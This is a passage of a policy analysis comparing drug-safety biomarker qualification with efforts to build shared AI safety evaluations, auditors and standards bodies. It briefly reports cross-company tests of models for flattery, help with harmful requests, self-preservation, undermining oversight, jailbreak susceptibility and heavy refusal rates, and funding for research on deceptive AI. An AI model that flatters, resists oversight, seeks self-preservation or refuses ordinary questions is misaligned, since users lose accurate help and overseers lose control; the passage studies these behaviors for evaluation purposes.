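The FMF has published far more. By the end of July 2026 it had released 18 issue briefs, which are short papers on a single subject, and five longer technical reports. The first four reports cover assessing a model's capabilities, classifying risks and setting thresholds, reducing risks, and using outside assessors. The fifth, from February 2026, deals with advanced cyber risks.

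The work on biology is the most developed. According to the Frontier Model Forum's annual report, expert meetings every two months informed three of the briefs. One brief sorts biological safety tests into types. Another proposes that developers publish some test information, share some only with trusted experts, and keep some private. The third describes an emerging consensus on how capable a model must be in biology before its developer should do further assessments or add safeguards.

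A shared classification is useful groundwork because it makes clear how evaluations with the same name differ. Two companies might both say they have done a "biosafety evaluation" when one tested whether a model can answer textbook questions about viruses and the other tested whether it can help a novice in a laboratory.

But a consensus among experts is weaker evidence than a measurement. The PSTC could say that a KIM-1 level of about 1.9 times normal would raise a false alarm in roughly one uninjured rat in 20, because toxicologists could cut open the kidneys to see which rats were injured. Nobody can calculate a comparable error rate for an AI threshold without knowing which models are really dangerous. A developer can't ethically give a malicious amateur a model and wait to see whether he makes a pathogen, so it has to rely on substitutes such as written questions or harmless laboratory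 tasks.

The person or program that marks the answers can also make mistakes. Developers often use a second AI model to decide whether an answer was harmful, under rules the developer wrote. They should be cautious about relying on its judgments, because even trained pathologists looking at the same slides disagreed about 42% of the Novartis rats.

### The AI Safety Fund

The FMF's other main contribution is money for outside researchers. In late 2023, its four founding companies and several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, set up the AI Safety Fund, which is worth about $12 million. The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biological safety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behavior by AI systems. The second round, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on biosecurity,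 cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content.

One grant helped produce the Virology Capabilities Test, the closest thing the FMF has to a shared laboratory test. The biosecurity group SecureBio's test contains 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many with original photographs or microscope images. Answering them takes troubleshooting skill that people normally learn in a laboratory, so a high score is more worrying than one on a textbook exam. Company safety teams, regulators and academics can all get the questions.

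Several developers can give their models the same test, just as Merck and Novartis both measured KIM-1. Their scores are comparable only if they run it the same way. A model that can search the web or try each question ten times may do much better than one that gets one attempt without web access. An outside group could check the scores by running the test on every model itself, or developers could try to reproduce one another's results.

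Another recipient, Nemesys Insights, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts that test whether models would help with bacterial weapons. At the time of the annual report, the prompts were still under review to determine whether publishing them would be dangerous. The delay is reasonable, but the prompts can't become a shared test until other developers have them.

The fund is now less independent of the companies than it was. An outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, so the FMF took over the fund and made the second round of grants. The FMF now chooses which researchers are paid to find problems with AI models, including its members' models. The second round covers the right subjects, but a researcher who hopes for another grant might hesitate to publish a harsh result about a member's model. A new outside administrator would remove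 that worry.

The two rounds account for at least $9.2 million of the $12 million, so there may not be much left to administer. The FMF plans to spend the rest on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles. A few hundred thousand dollars would probably pay for a modest project in which several developers run the same test and an outsider compares the results.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

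There is no public record of either AI body getting its members to repeat each other's evaluations. The FMF's members may do this privately under their information-sharing agreement, but the FMF hasn't published any comparison of results.

OpenAI and Anthropic belonged to both the NIST AI Consortium and the Frontier Model Forum, but they carried out the best-known exercise of this kind outside both bodies. In the early summer of 2025, each company ran some of its in-house safety tests on the other's publicly released models. Each switched off some of the external filters that would normally have blocked the test questions. They published their findings at the same time that August.

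Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini flattered users, helped with harmful requests, tried to preserve themselves, or could undermine human oversight. It found that o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before they answer, behaved as well as its own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including some about biological weapons. Every model from either company except o3 was prone to flattery to some degree.

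OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did well when a user's instructions conflicted with higher-priority ones, but were easier to jailbreak than its own o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to elicit made-up answers, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less and gave more wrong answers. Which behavior is safer depends on the user. A doctor might prefer a refusal to an invented dose, but constant refusals might be useless to someone planning a holiday.

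Anthropic reported that a rival's models had done as well as its own, which makes the results more believable. The exercise also showed that two fierce competitors could arrange such tests in a few months without a regulator, a convener or a patent policy.

The exercise had a different purpose from the PSTC's, though. Merck and Novartis wanted to know whether KIM-1 was a good test, so they used it in separate laboratories and compared its performance. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly wanted to know how each other's models behaved. If Anthropic's test for flattery was flawed, running it on OpenAI's models wouldn't necessarily reveal the flaw. The companies would have learned more about the test if both had run it on the same model and compared their scores.

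Each company had also developed its tests while working on its own models. It might have trained those models to avoid the faults its tests detect, which would make a rival's models look worse by comparison. Or it might have understood its own models well enough to find weaknesses it would miss in someone else's. It is hard to know which effect was larger. A third company could have helped settle this by running both sets of tests.

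The companies described the exercise as a pilot. Because developers have replaced all the models involved, it is now mainly useful as a procedure that others could copy. The FMF could ask each of its six members to test one other member's model every year. That would take six tests a year, compared with 30 if every member tested every other member's model.

### The arithmetic of pooling trials

Companies that run the same test might also want to combine their results, because rare failures are very hard to measure. Even if a model refuses all 1,000 dangerous requests that a developer sends it, its true failure rate might still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, which is the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent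 with the result. It is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about 0.3%, or three failures per 1,000 requests. If each of the six FMF members ran 1,000 trials without a failure, pooling all 6,000 would lower the bound to about 0.05%. Each company's safety claim would then seem six times stronger, even though no company had run any extra tests.

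This works only if the six models fail at the same rate, and there is no reason to expect that. Suppose five of the models never fail and the sixth fails once in every 500 requests, a rate of 0.2%. The sixth model has about a 13.5% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure. If it does, the companies will report a pooled bound of 0.05% even though one model fails four times as often. Over a million such requests, that model would fail about 2,000 times, while a customer relying on the pooled figure would expect no more than 500 failures.

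The pooled bound is still correct for the average of the six models, which is about 0.03% in this example. But people use individual models, and the evidence for any one of them is its own 1,000 trials, so its bound is still 0.3%.

Other problems apply even to a single model. A thousand rewordings of the same request provide much less information than a thousand different requests, because a model that refuses the first version will probably refuse most of the others. People who attack models also look for the rare request that works and then use it repeatedly, rather than choosing requests at random. When the developer updates the model, the results of old trials may no longer apply.

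Kidneys vary too, though less than AI models do. *The Current State of the Art in Acute Kidney Injury* (Devarajan, 2020) reports that in mice, the gene for KIM-1 becomes more active after the kidney's blood supply is interrupted, but not in a common model of severe infection. A researcher who grouped all kidney injuries together could get a respectable average score for KIM-1 and miss that it hardly responds to one of the major causes.

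The PSTC avoided most of this by analyzing each laboratory's rats separately and comparing the results. It also combined evidence only about its tests, not about the safety of its members' drugs, so a good result for one company's compound didn't make a rival's look safer. AI developers could do something similar with a test for dangerous answers. Each company would run the test on one of its models with the safeguards on and then off, and the group would compare how reliably the test distinguished the two.

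## Getting a regulator or other decision-maker to rely on the methods

In 2018, after 12 years of work by the PSTC's members, the FDA decided that any drug developer could rely on their six-marker urine panel. The agency calls such a decision a qualification, and it covers only a stated purpose and conditions, known as the context of use. Under the FDA's *Qualification Decision and Executive Summary*, a company can use the panel in an application to test a drug in people or to sell the drug without resubmitting the evidence for the panel, and the FDA's reviewers don't assess that evidence again.

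The FDA qualifies the biomarker itself, not a particular kit for measuring it. According to the FDA's *Qualifying a Biomarker through the Biomarker Qualification Program*, a company can use a different laboratory method if it shows that the method measures the marker reliably and in a similar way. Qualification is optional. A company can instead ask the FDA to accept a biomarker for one drug only, but its rivals must then make their own case for using the biomarker.

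### How the FDA advises first and decides later

A biomarker goes through three stages. The developer, often a consortium, first sends the FDA a letter of intent that describes the biomarker, the need for it, the way to measure it and the proposed context of use. If the FDA accepts the letter, the developer submits a plan for gathering evidence, and later a full package with the results. The FDA aims to review the letter in three months, the plan in six and the full package in ten, according to the Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives*.

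The PSTC and its partner, the FNIH, are now going through this process again with a kidney panel for a wider group, early-trial participants with normal kidney function. They submitted their plan in September 2022. The FDA's *Qualification Plan Determination Letter* (2024) accepted it in December 2024 and listed scientific issues for the full package to address. The FDA has not yet agreed to the panel itself. The consortium waited more than two years for this response, but it learned of the agency's doubts before it had finished its case.

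The FDA's status as an adviser to the PSTC, not a member, matters most when the agency formally reviews the evidence. The companies ran the experiments themselves, so the FDA can reject the results without rejecting its own work. According to the FDA's *Biomarker Qualification Program Submission Frequently Asked Questions*, specialists from its drug center and, where needed, its other centers carry out the review, overseen by senior officials.

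The FDA is still not fully impartial, even leaving aside its funding of C-Path, because it both advises and judges. An official who recommended a study in the second year may hesitate to call it inadequate in the sixth. But the FDA does sometimes refuse, which is the best evidence that it remains free to do so. In a related program for patient questionnaires, it rejected one after the final stage of review. It also limited the 2018 kidney panel to use in healthy volunteers after seeing the cancer patients' results.

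European regulators also let scientists who neither advised nor belonged to a consortium object before a decision is final. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) released its conclusions on the PSTC's seven rat markers for public comment in May 2008, extended the comment deadline to July, and issued the final version in January 2009.

Regulators can also issue a letter of support, which encourages researchers to keep studying a biomarker but doesn't mean the regulators have accepted it. The PSTC has received several, for markers of damage to the muscles, liver, blood vessels and pancreas. A letter may help a consortium persuade more companies to collect data, but a company that uses the marker still has to justify it to the FDA.

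### What the kidney panel can and cannot do

The 2018 context of use is narrow. Companies may use the panel alongside the standard tests in Phase 1 trials, which are the first tests of a drug in people. The volunteers must be healthy, and there must already be reason to suspect that the drug could injure the kidney's tubules.

Suppose a drug caused reversible tubule damage in rats and raised their KIM-1. The company gives a low dose to eight volunteers, measures the six markers before and after, and combines each person's six changes into one number. It then combines the eight people's numbers in the same way, using the eighth root instead of the sixth. It compares the result with a threshold from the FDA's tables, which depends on the size of the group and the rate of false alarms the company will accept. If the result is above the threshold, the group no longer looks like untreated healthy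 people, and the company has to investigate why, because the cause may lie outside the kidneys.

The group's number can hide harm to one person. If the combined number triples in one of eight volunteers and stays the same in the rest, the group's result is only about 1.15. The FDA therefore tells companies to follow up any marked change in a single volunteer, and it did not qualify the panel for monitoring individual patients.

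The FDA also noted that nobody had settled when to collect the urine, so a company could miss an injury by sampling too early or too late. It added that the thresholds came from particular laboratory kits and might not suit others. The FDA's *BQRT Review of PSTC Nephrotoxicity Biomarkers* accepted the rat markers for detecting sudden drug damage in rat kidneys but called their wider usefulness uncertain, because the evidence came from a limited number of compounds and animals.

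A narrow context can still be valuable. Doctors usually check for liver damage by measuring the enzyme ALT, but injured muscles release ALT too. In a trial for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that destroys muscle, a high reading may not indicate liver damage. The PSTC proposed another enzyme, GLDH, which comes mainly from the liver. The FDA qualified it for use alongside the standard tests, particularly in people with muscle injury. C-Path's *BmDR Quarterly Newsletter* dates that decision to November 2025.

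### How many methods get through, and how long they take

Most attempts don't end in qualification. Hendrikse, Llinares Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Biomarkers in Medicines Development*, counted 77 biomarker procedures at the EMA from 2008 to 2020. Nine (12%) ended in a qualification opinion, the European equivalent of an FDA qualification. The rest were not all failures. Eighteen of the 77 were follow-ups to earlier procedures, and a procedure can also end in advice on a developer's plans, which may be all the developer wanted at that point. The nine also exclude the PSTC's rat markers, apparently because the EMA handled them in a pilot.

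Consortia and foundations started 41 of the procedures and companies started 36, but companies started only three of the 18 follow-ups. A company that can get a biomarker accepted for its own drug probably sees little point in going back for a decision that would help its rivals just as much.

Consortia need time to get methods qualified, and the PSTC has had 20 years. The Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between the European Union and the drug industry, funded several projects that aimed at qualification, but none had achieved it by 2022. Hendrikse and colleagues suggest that the initiative's usual funding period of five to six years may be too short.

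The FDA's figures look similar. *Hurry Up and Wait* (Collins, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agency had accepted 61 biomarker projects by July 2025 and qualified eight. Half of the 61 were still at the letter-of-intent stage, and the most recent qualification was in 2018. The FDA then qualified three more biomarkers in November and December 2025, including the PSTC's liver marker, according to AgencyIQ's *At Friends of Cancer Research meeting, excitement over novel cancer biomarkers*. The first eight all went through an older process, so these three were apparently the first to complete the process Congress established in 2016.

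Both the FDA and developers cause delays. The FDA took a median of 14 months to review a plan, more than twice its target. For the 12 projects submitted since it issued its final guidance in November 2020, it took a median of 13.4 months to review a letter of intent, against a target of three. Developers took a median of 32 months to produce a plan after the FDA accepted their letter of intent.

The FDA's database lacks the dates needed to calculate how long biomarker qualification takes from start to finish. The best available figure comes from the related program for questionnaires and other measures of how patients feel and function. *Has FDA's Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?* (Yang, Bousnina and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven of 86 measures had been qualified by October 2024, after an average of six years. C-Path developed four of the seven,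 and those took about seven years each.

Six years would be far too long for many AI tests. Meserole told Congress that by April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model had completed every task in CyBench, a widely used test of hacking skill. That test can no longer distinguish a very capable model from an even better one.

### Whether drug developers use qualified methods

Even a qualified method may go unused. Yang and colleagues, some of whom work for the drug company Genentech, searched the FDA's approval documents for the seven qualified measures. The agency had used three of them to help weigh the benefits and risks of 11 drugs, though never as the main measure of whether a drug worked. C-Path's four measures did not appear in the documents.

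The most successful of the seven, a heart-failure questionnaire from Kansas City, featured in an approval in 2003, but the FDA didn't qualify it until 2020, which raises doubts about how much qualification adds. Another questionnaire, for a chronic lung disease, had been qualified for years when the FDA told a company that the questionnaire was suitable only for exploratory use in that company's trial. The labels of three drugs for the disease mention a rival questionnaire that the FDA never qualified.

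In Europe, researchers use qualified biomarkers, but often outside the context they were qualified for. The EMA had qualified low levels of one protein together with high levels of another to select patients for Alzheimer's trials. Hendrikse and colleagues found 28 trials that used one or both proteins, and only six used the combination the EMA had qualified. The EMA was partly responsible, because it never defined "low" or "high". Some of the other uses may have been scientifically sound, but the EMA's opinion didn't cover them.

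The kidney markers have done better. C-Path (2026) announced a paper reporting that more registered trials have used them as planned safety measures since 2018, with examples from several companies. Its authors work for Genentech, Merck and C-Path, so they have a stake in the panel's success. Pfizer, a founding member of the PSTC, has a stake too. Ravindra, Fader and colleagues (2024) describe how Pfizer used the panel for two drugs that had injured rats' kidneys. One of the drugs was in a Phase 2 trial, which is beyond the panel's qualified context. Takei reports that HESI's animal markers had become routine across the industry by 2015, though that is HESI's own assessment.

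*Drug-induced kidney injury* (Connor, Roberts and Tong, 2024) still names the older tests, blood creatinine and urea nitrogen, as the standard markers, and two of the three researchers work at the FDA's toxicology center. This is consistent with the 2018 decision, which added the panel to the standard tests without replacing them.

Some of the program's users doubt that a qualification counts for as much as the FDA promises. Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026) draws on a working group that included drug company employees and C-Path's chief executive. The group reported that companies weren't sure whether the officials reviewing a drug would accept a qualified biomarker without further justification. It also complained that a consortium or company pays for evidence that everyone can then use. The group has a reason to emphasize these problems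 because it wants more resources for the program, but its members have also been through the process.

### Who could accept an AI safety method

The PSTC submitted its kidney markers to the FDA, but neither AI body has an equivalent organization to which it could submit a finished method. Several organizations each have part of the FDA's role.

| Decision-maker | Power over AI models | Formal standing for a method agreed by the NIST consortium or the FMF |
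|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Consortium | None | None |
| Private standards bodies | None, but others can require their standards | Only if a body adopts the method |
| CAISI | Tests models with the developer's agreement | None, though CAISI could choose to use it |
| US pre-release framework | Early access to models, formally voluntary | None that is public |
| European Commission | Can evaluate models, restrict sales and impose fines | None automatically, but a European standard could supply it |

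The public wording that NIST requires of members states that NIST neither evaluates nor endorses products. A developer that ran a consortium test before releasing a model therefore couldn't present a good result as NIST's approval.

The consortium's zero drafts have a clearer destination, because they go to private standards bodies, whose committees can rewrite or reject them. If a committee adopts one, it becomes a voluntary standard, which has legal force only when a law or contract requires it. The FMF can reach the same committees without NIST. It contributes to standards work, and Meserole cited a project on managing the risks of frontier AI at INCITS, a US standards body for information technology.

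CAISI tests companies' models under agreements separate from the consortium. Meserole pointed to a May 2026 deal that extended this work by letting the government review technology firms' models for national-security risks before release. If CAISI adopted a test from the consortium's Chemical and Biological Security group, developers would have a strong practical reason to run it themselves first. But the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no known procedure for declaring that every developer may rely on a method. CAISI is also part of NIST, which runs the consortium, so the same agency would have led the work and then judged it, without the separation that protects the FDA's judgment.

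The June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

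A company facing such a gate would value a test that it knew the government would accept. But The Information reported in November 2026 that officials would not disclose how the Trump administration's AI testing framework worked (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Developers therefore can't prepare evidence to meet the framework's criteria, and neither the consortium nor the FMF can tell whether the government would accept its methods.

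The European Union has the most explicit powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them using standardized, state-of-the-art protocols.

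A method from either US body has no special status under that requirement. It could gain one if European standards bodies included it in a harmonized standard, written at the Commission's request. A developer that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act the standard covers. This is the closest thing AI has to qualification, because any developer could use the standard without defending the method from the beginning. Until a standard exists, developers can rely on an approved code of practice to show compliance, which gives the FMF's methods a second route to recognition under the Act.

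### Whether anything can replace an approval gate

A skeptic would expect AI companies to start developing joint methods and never finish them. The drug companies had good reason to keep working on the kidney panel for 12 years, because the FDA can stop a trial or refuse to approve a drug. An AI developer that abandons a joint test in its third year loses very little, because it can still release its next model, and its rivals will probably be too busy with their own models to object.

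The drug record supports this only in part. Half of the FDA's accepted biomarker projects were still at the first stage in 2025, so even a strict gate doesn't ensure that companies finish. The FDA also used the Kansas City questionnaire to judge drugs for many years before qualifying it, because officials with power over a product found the results useful. AI methods could spread in the same way, without formal qualification, if someone who can block a sale or a release kept asking for the results.

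Large customers could rely on the methods when deciding which models to buy. A government department could refuse to buy a model unless the seller provided results from a named test, and most leading developers want government contracts. But buyers mainly worry about harm to themselves. A hospital would want to know whether a model invents drug doses, and would have much less reason to pay for a test of whether it helps strangers make a pathogen.

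Insurers have a similar limitation. They could charge less to companies that pass a test once they had evidence that passing predicts fewer claims. They might have that evidence within a few years for leaks of customer data, but they would have no claims to study for a catastrophe that has never happened, and the damage could exceed what they could pay.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, addresses the larger risks. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The FMF's reports are obvious candidates for such best practices, since six leading developers agreed on them. Still, this requirement is much weaker than having to pass a particular test, and the Act doesn't give any FMF method the status that a qualified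 biomarker has.

FMF members could also bind themselves by each promising not to release a model until an outside laboratory had run an agreed test. Setting this up would take months instead of years, but a company can drop its promise when a rival is about to overtake it. The promise would be harder to drop if the company wrote it into contracts with customers, who could then sue if the company broke it.

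European law looks like the strongest substitute, because it combines real penalties with a way for an outside method to gain legal weight. But it applies only to models offered in Europe, and a developer might release a model elsewhere first. Companies that have to meet a standard may also help write it, and they would all benefit from an easy one. The drug companies had the same conflict of interest when they proposed tests for their own products. The FDA's reviewers dealt with it by questioning the pathologists' grades and asking for a second reading of the slides. A standards committee would have to be equally willing to demand the raw results.

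## Adding the missing features: a design for AI and its difficulties

AI developers could build most of what C-Path has without waiting for a regulator. They would need contracts and a few million dollars a year, and only the final addition may need a new law. The order of the additions matters because companies won't contribute data until they trust the organization that holds it, and officials can't sensibly judge a method that only its inventor has tried.

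| Addition | NIST AI Consortium | Frontier Model Forum | New body | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent manager, mixed funding | No, but NIST could pay a nonprofit to run a task group | Only if the six firms give up control of the board | Yes | A charter and about $3.5 million a year |
| Contribution agreements with access set by the owner | Only with a new contract template | Yes, alongside its present agreement | Yes | A standard contract and secure servers |
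| Small first project | Yes | Yes | Yes | A few hundred thousand dollars |
| Members repeating each other's tests | Yes, starting with noncommercial models | Yes | Yes | A contract on access and publication |
| Official adviser and separate judge | NIST could advise but shouldn't also judge | Could invite both | Could invite both | A memorandum with an agency, and perhaps a law |

### An independent manager with mixed funding

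An AI body modeled on C-Path would have a board that appoints the manager, and only a minority of the directors would come from AI developers. The developers could still choose research questions through a steering group, much as paying members do in C-Path's consortia.

The budget could be fairly small. C-Path's programs average about $1.8 million a year each, though an AI program would have to spend more on security. Suppose six developers each paid $250,000 a year, foundations together paid $1 million, and a government paid $1 million. The body would have $3.5 million, and no single payer would supply more than 29% of it. If one developer left, the body would lose 7% of its budget, whereas the FMF would lose about a sixth.

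NIST can't offer this kind of independence, because its consortium manager answers to the Commerce Department. The FMF's six companies could rewrite its bylaws, but they would be voting to give up control of their own trade association. The FMF could more realistically help found a separate 501(c)(3) charity and leave its own board unchanged. The companies would still have a private place to talk, and foundations could give to the charity more easily than to a business association.

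The AI Safety Fund also has mixed funding, and its outside manager announced its own closure in less than two years. A new body should therefore build a reserve early.

### Contribution agreements that let the owner set access

C-Path's contracts with data owners and users would need some changes for AI. Users should work in an online workspace and download nothing unless the owner agrees. The contracts should ban training models on the data and let owners hide any description that might help an attacker.

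The body could also save time by using a standard form instead of negotiating separately for each data set. The data's owner would choose who could see the data (the body's staff, approved researchers or all members) and a release date. Once a company's lawyers had accepted the form, its researchers might be able to contribute a second data set in days.

The FMF could use such a form alongside its existing agreement, which suits urgent warnings better. In its progress update, the FMF already said that it wants to build "additional secure, structured pathways" for companies and governments to exchange information about threats. NIST would have to rewrite its template so that information could pass between members, and freedom-of-information law would still apply to anything in NIST's files.

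None of this requires a new statute. The members should notify the antitrust agencies within 90 days of signing, to limit the damages they might owe in a lawsuit. But a private contract can't stop a court from ordering a company to produce its warnings and test results. If fear of such orders kept companies from contributing, only legislation could fully remove that fear.

### A small first project

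The PSTC started with kidneys because the existing tests were poor and pathologists could check the new ones against the tissue. A first AI project should also choose an area where existing tests are poor and new ones can be checked, and its data should be fairly harmless to share.

One candidate is the AI grader that developers use to mark answers as harmful or safe. The body could collect 2,000 answers to moderately sensitive requests and have three experts judge each one without knowing which model wrote it. Each developer would then run its grader on the same answers, and the body would publish how often each grader disagreed with the experts. No developer would have to reveal an unreleased model or circulate instructions for making a pathogen.

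At ten minutes per judgment, the experts would need 1,000 hours, which would cost $150,000 at $150 an hour. The AI Safety Fund could pay for that from its remaining money. NIST's group on evaluation methods could also do the project, since its job is to find gaps in the science. The experts would sometimes disagree, as the pathologists did, and measuring how often would be a useful result in itself.

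### Members repeating one another's tests

The FMF's members have already accepted this idea in principle. The Frontier Model Forum's (2025) technical report on third-party assessments describes "confirmatory" assessments, which examine how a developer did its own testing and whether the results support its conclusions, and may include replication testing. The report distinguishes these from robustness assessments, in which an outsider applies independent methods. The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic was closer to a robustness assessment.

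For a true replication, two developers would run the same test on the same model. An open model built by a university would be a good first choice. NIST could then take part as a third laboratory, as the FDA's laboratory did for KIM-1, without evaluating a commercial product.

Tests on commercial models would need a contract that specifies how many questions the tester may ask and which filters the owner will switch off. The contract would also forbid the tester from training its own models on the answers. Before anyone sees a result, the members should agree to publish everything, including scores that drop when checked again, as KIM-1's did.

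Researchers at rival companies already cooperate on methods. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research. The paper presents a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common in a model during reinforcement learning (RL), the training stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. A note attributes the broader judgments to the Apollo authors alone, so the other researchers could help with the mathematics without committing their employers to Apollo's opinions.

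### An official body that advises first and judges later

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) could be the adviser. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers its expertise to an industry-wide effort on best practice that could later inform formal standards. It has three years of experience testing advanced models, and it says it is not trying to impose requirements on developers. AISI could therefore tell a project at an early stage what evidence it would find persuasive, but it couldn't make its conclusion binding.

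CAISI is the obvious American choice, but it isn't currently well suited to the job. A long project needs advisers who will still be there in its second year, and CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

Any agency that took part would need two teams. One would attend meetings and comment on plans. The other would stay away from the project, receive the raw results at the end, invite public comment, and publish a decision specifying a context of use. This separation would still be a weak safeguard if CAISI judged work by NIST's own consortium. European standards bodies would be more independent judges of an American project, and their decisions could carry legal weight.

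An agency could start this with a memorandum of understanding like the one C-Path and the FDA signed in 2005. But a memorandum alone would not bind the officials who review models before release to the decision. The president could order them to accept results from a recognized method, but a successor could cancel that order. Congress could make the arrangement last by writing it into law, as it did for the FDA's qualification process in 2016.

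### The planned Standards Authority and the outside auditors

Developers are meanwhile setting up other kinds of organizations. A convener brings companies together to find out which methods work. A rule-setter decides what companies should do, and an assessor examines one company at a time. For a test of hacking skill, a convener would find out whether different laboratories get the same score for the same model. A rule-setter would decide which score requires extra safeguards. An assessor would check whether a particular company ran the test properly and added any required safeguards.

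Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to create a rule-setting body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modeled on FINRA, the self-regulator of US brokers. The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, and in July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator for AI models (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, Claims Journal, 2026). But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (*Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, Gold, 2026), and a draft executive order stalled.

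OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information published the fullest account of the plan nine days later, in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which 李 summarizes in Chinese in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and it doesn't appear to have launched by early December.

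The planners hadn't decided whether the authority would test models itself. Some doubted that CAISI had the resources to do all the testing new models need, according to 李. They also hadn't settled membership, but they expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of evaluations. Those developers could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough.

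The comparison with FINRA is less reassuring than it sounds, because US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it and must approve most of its rules. The companies now plan to proceed without government oversight, and Stan notes that nobody has set out the authority's enforcement powers. A broker that FINRA expels generally can't continue doing business with the public, while an AI developer that left the authority could apparently carry on as before. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* pointed out in July that such a regulator's effectiveness would depend on how it was designed.

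The White House has chosen voluntary commitments for now. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a four-point plan that emphasizes independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Microsoft and Amazon, both FMF members, did not sign. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the six agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by January 31. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

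Six auditors may soon be looking for reliable tests at the same time. If each uses whatever tests its client already has, the public will get six reports that it can't compare. This is probably the best opportunity for a convener, because auditors would have an immediate use for methods that several laboratories had checked.

### Embedded assessors

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further and let outside assessors work inside their companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to *An update on independent evaluators*. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own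 risk teams. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

An assessor with this access can look for results that a company left out, while a convener like C-Path sees only the data that companies choose to contribute. But most of what the assessor learns has to stay inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which of them relied on redacted evidence.

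METR now has agreements with both companies. If it found the same flaw in both companies' tests, it might not be free to tell either one about the other. Under a contribution agreement, each company could give the relevant results to a neutral body, which could tell both that they share the flaw.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

A current dispute shows what a convener could add. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a shared measure of progress in AI in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued for comparing developers by their models' perplexity and using the results to inform safety standards. Developers could then commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's figures,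 along with several reasons for caution, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. The model reads the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Averaging over all *N* tokens gives the loss, and raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity:

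*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*N*</sub>), and perplexity = *e*<sup>*L*</sup>

Suppose a line of code has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%. The average loss is 1.04 nats per token (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms), and the perplexity is about 2.83. If the average loss were exactly 1 nat, the perplexity would be about 2.72, and the model would be about as uncertain as someone choosing at random among 2.72 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

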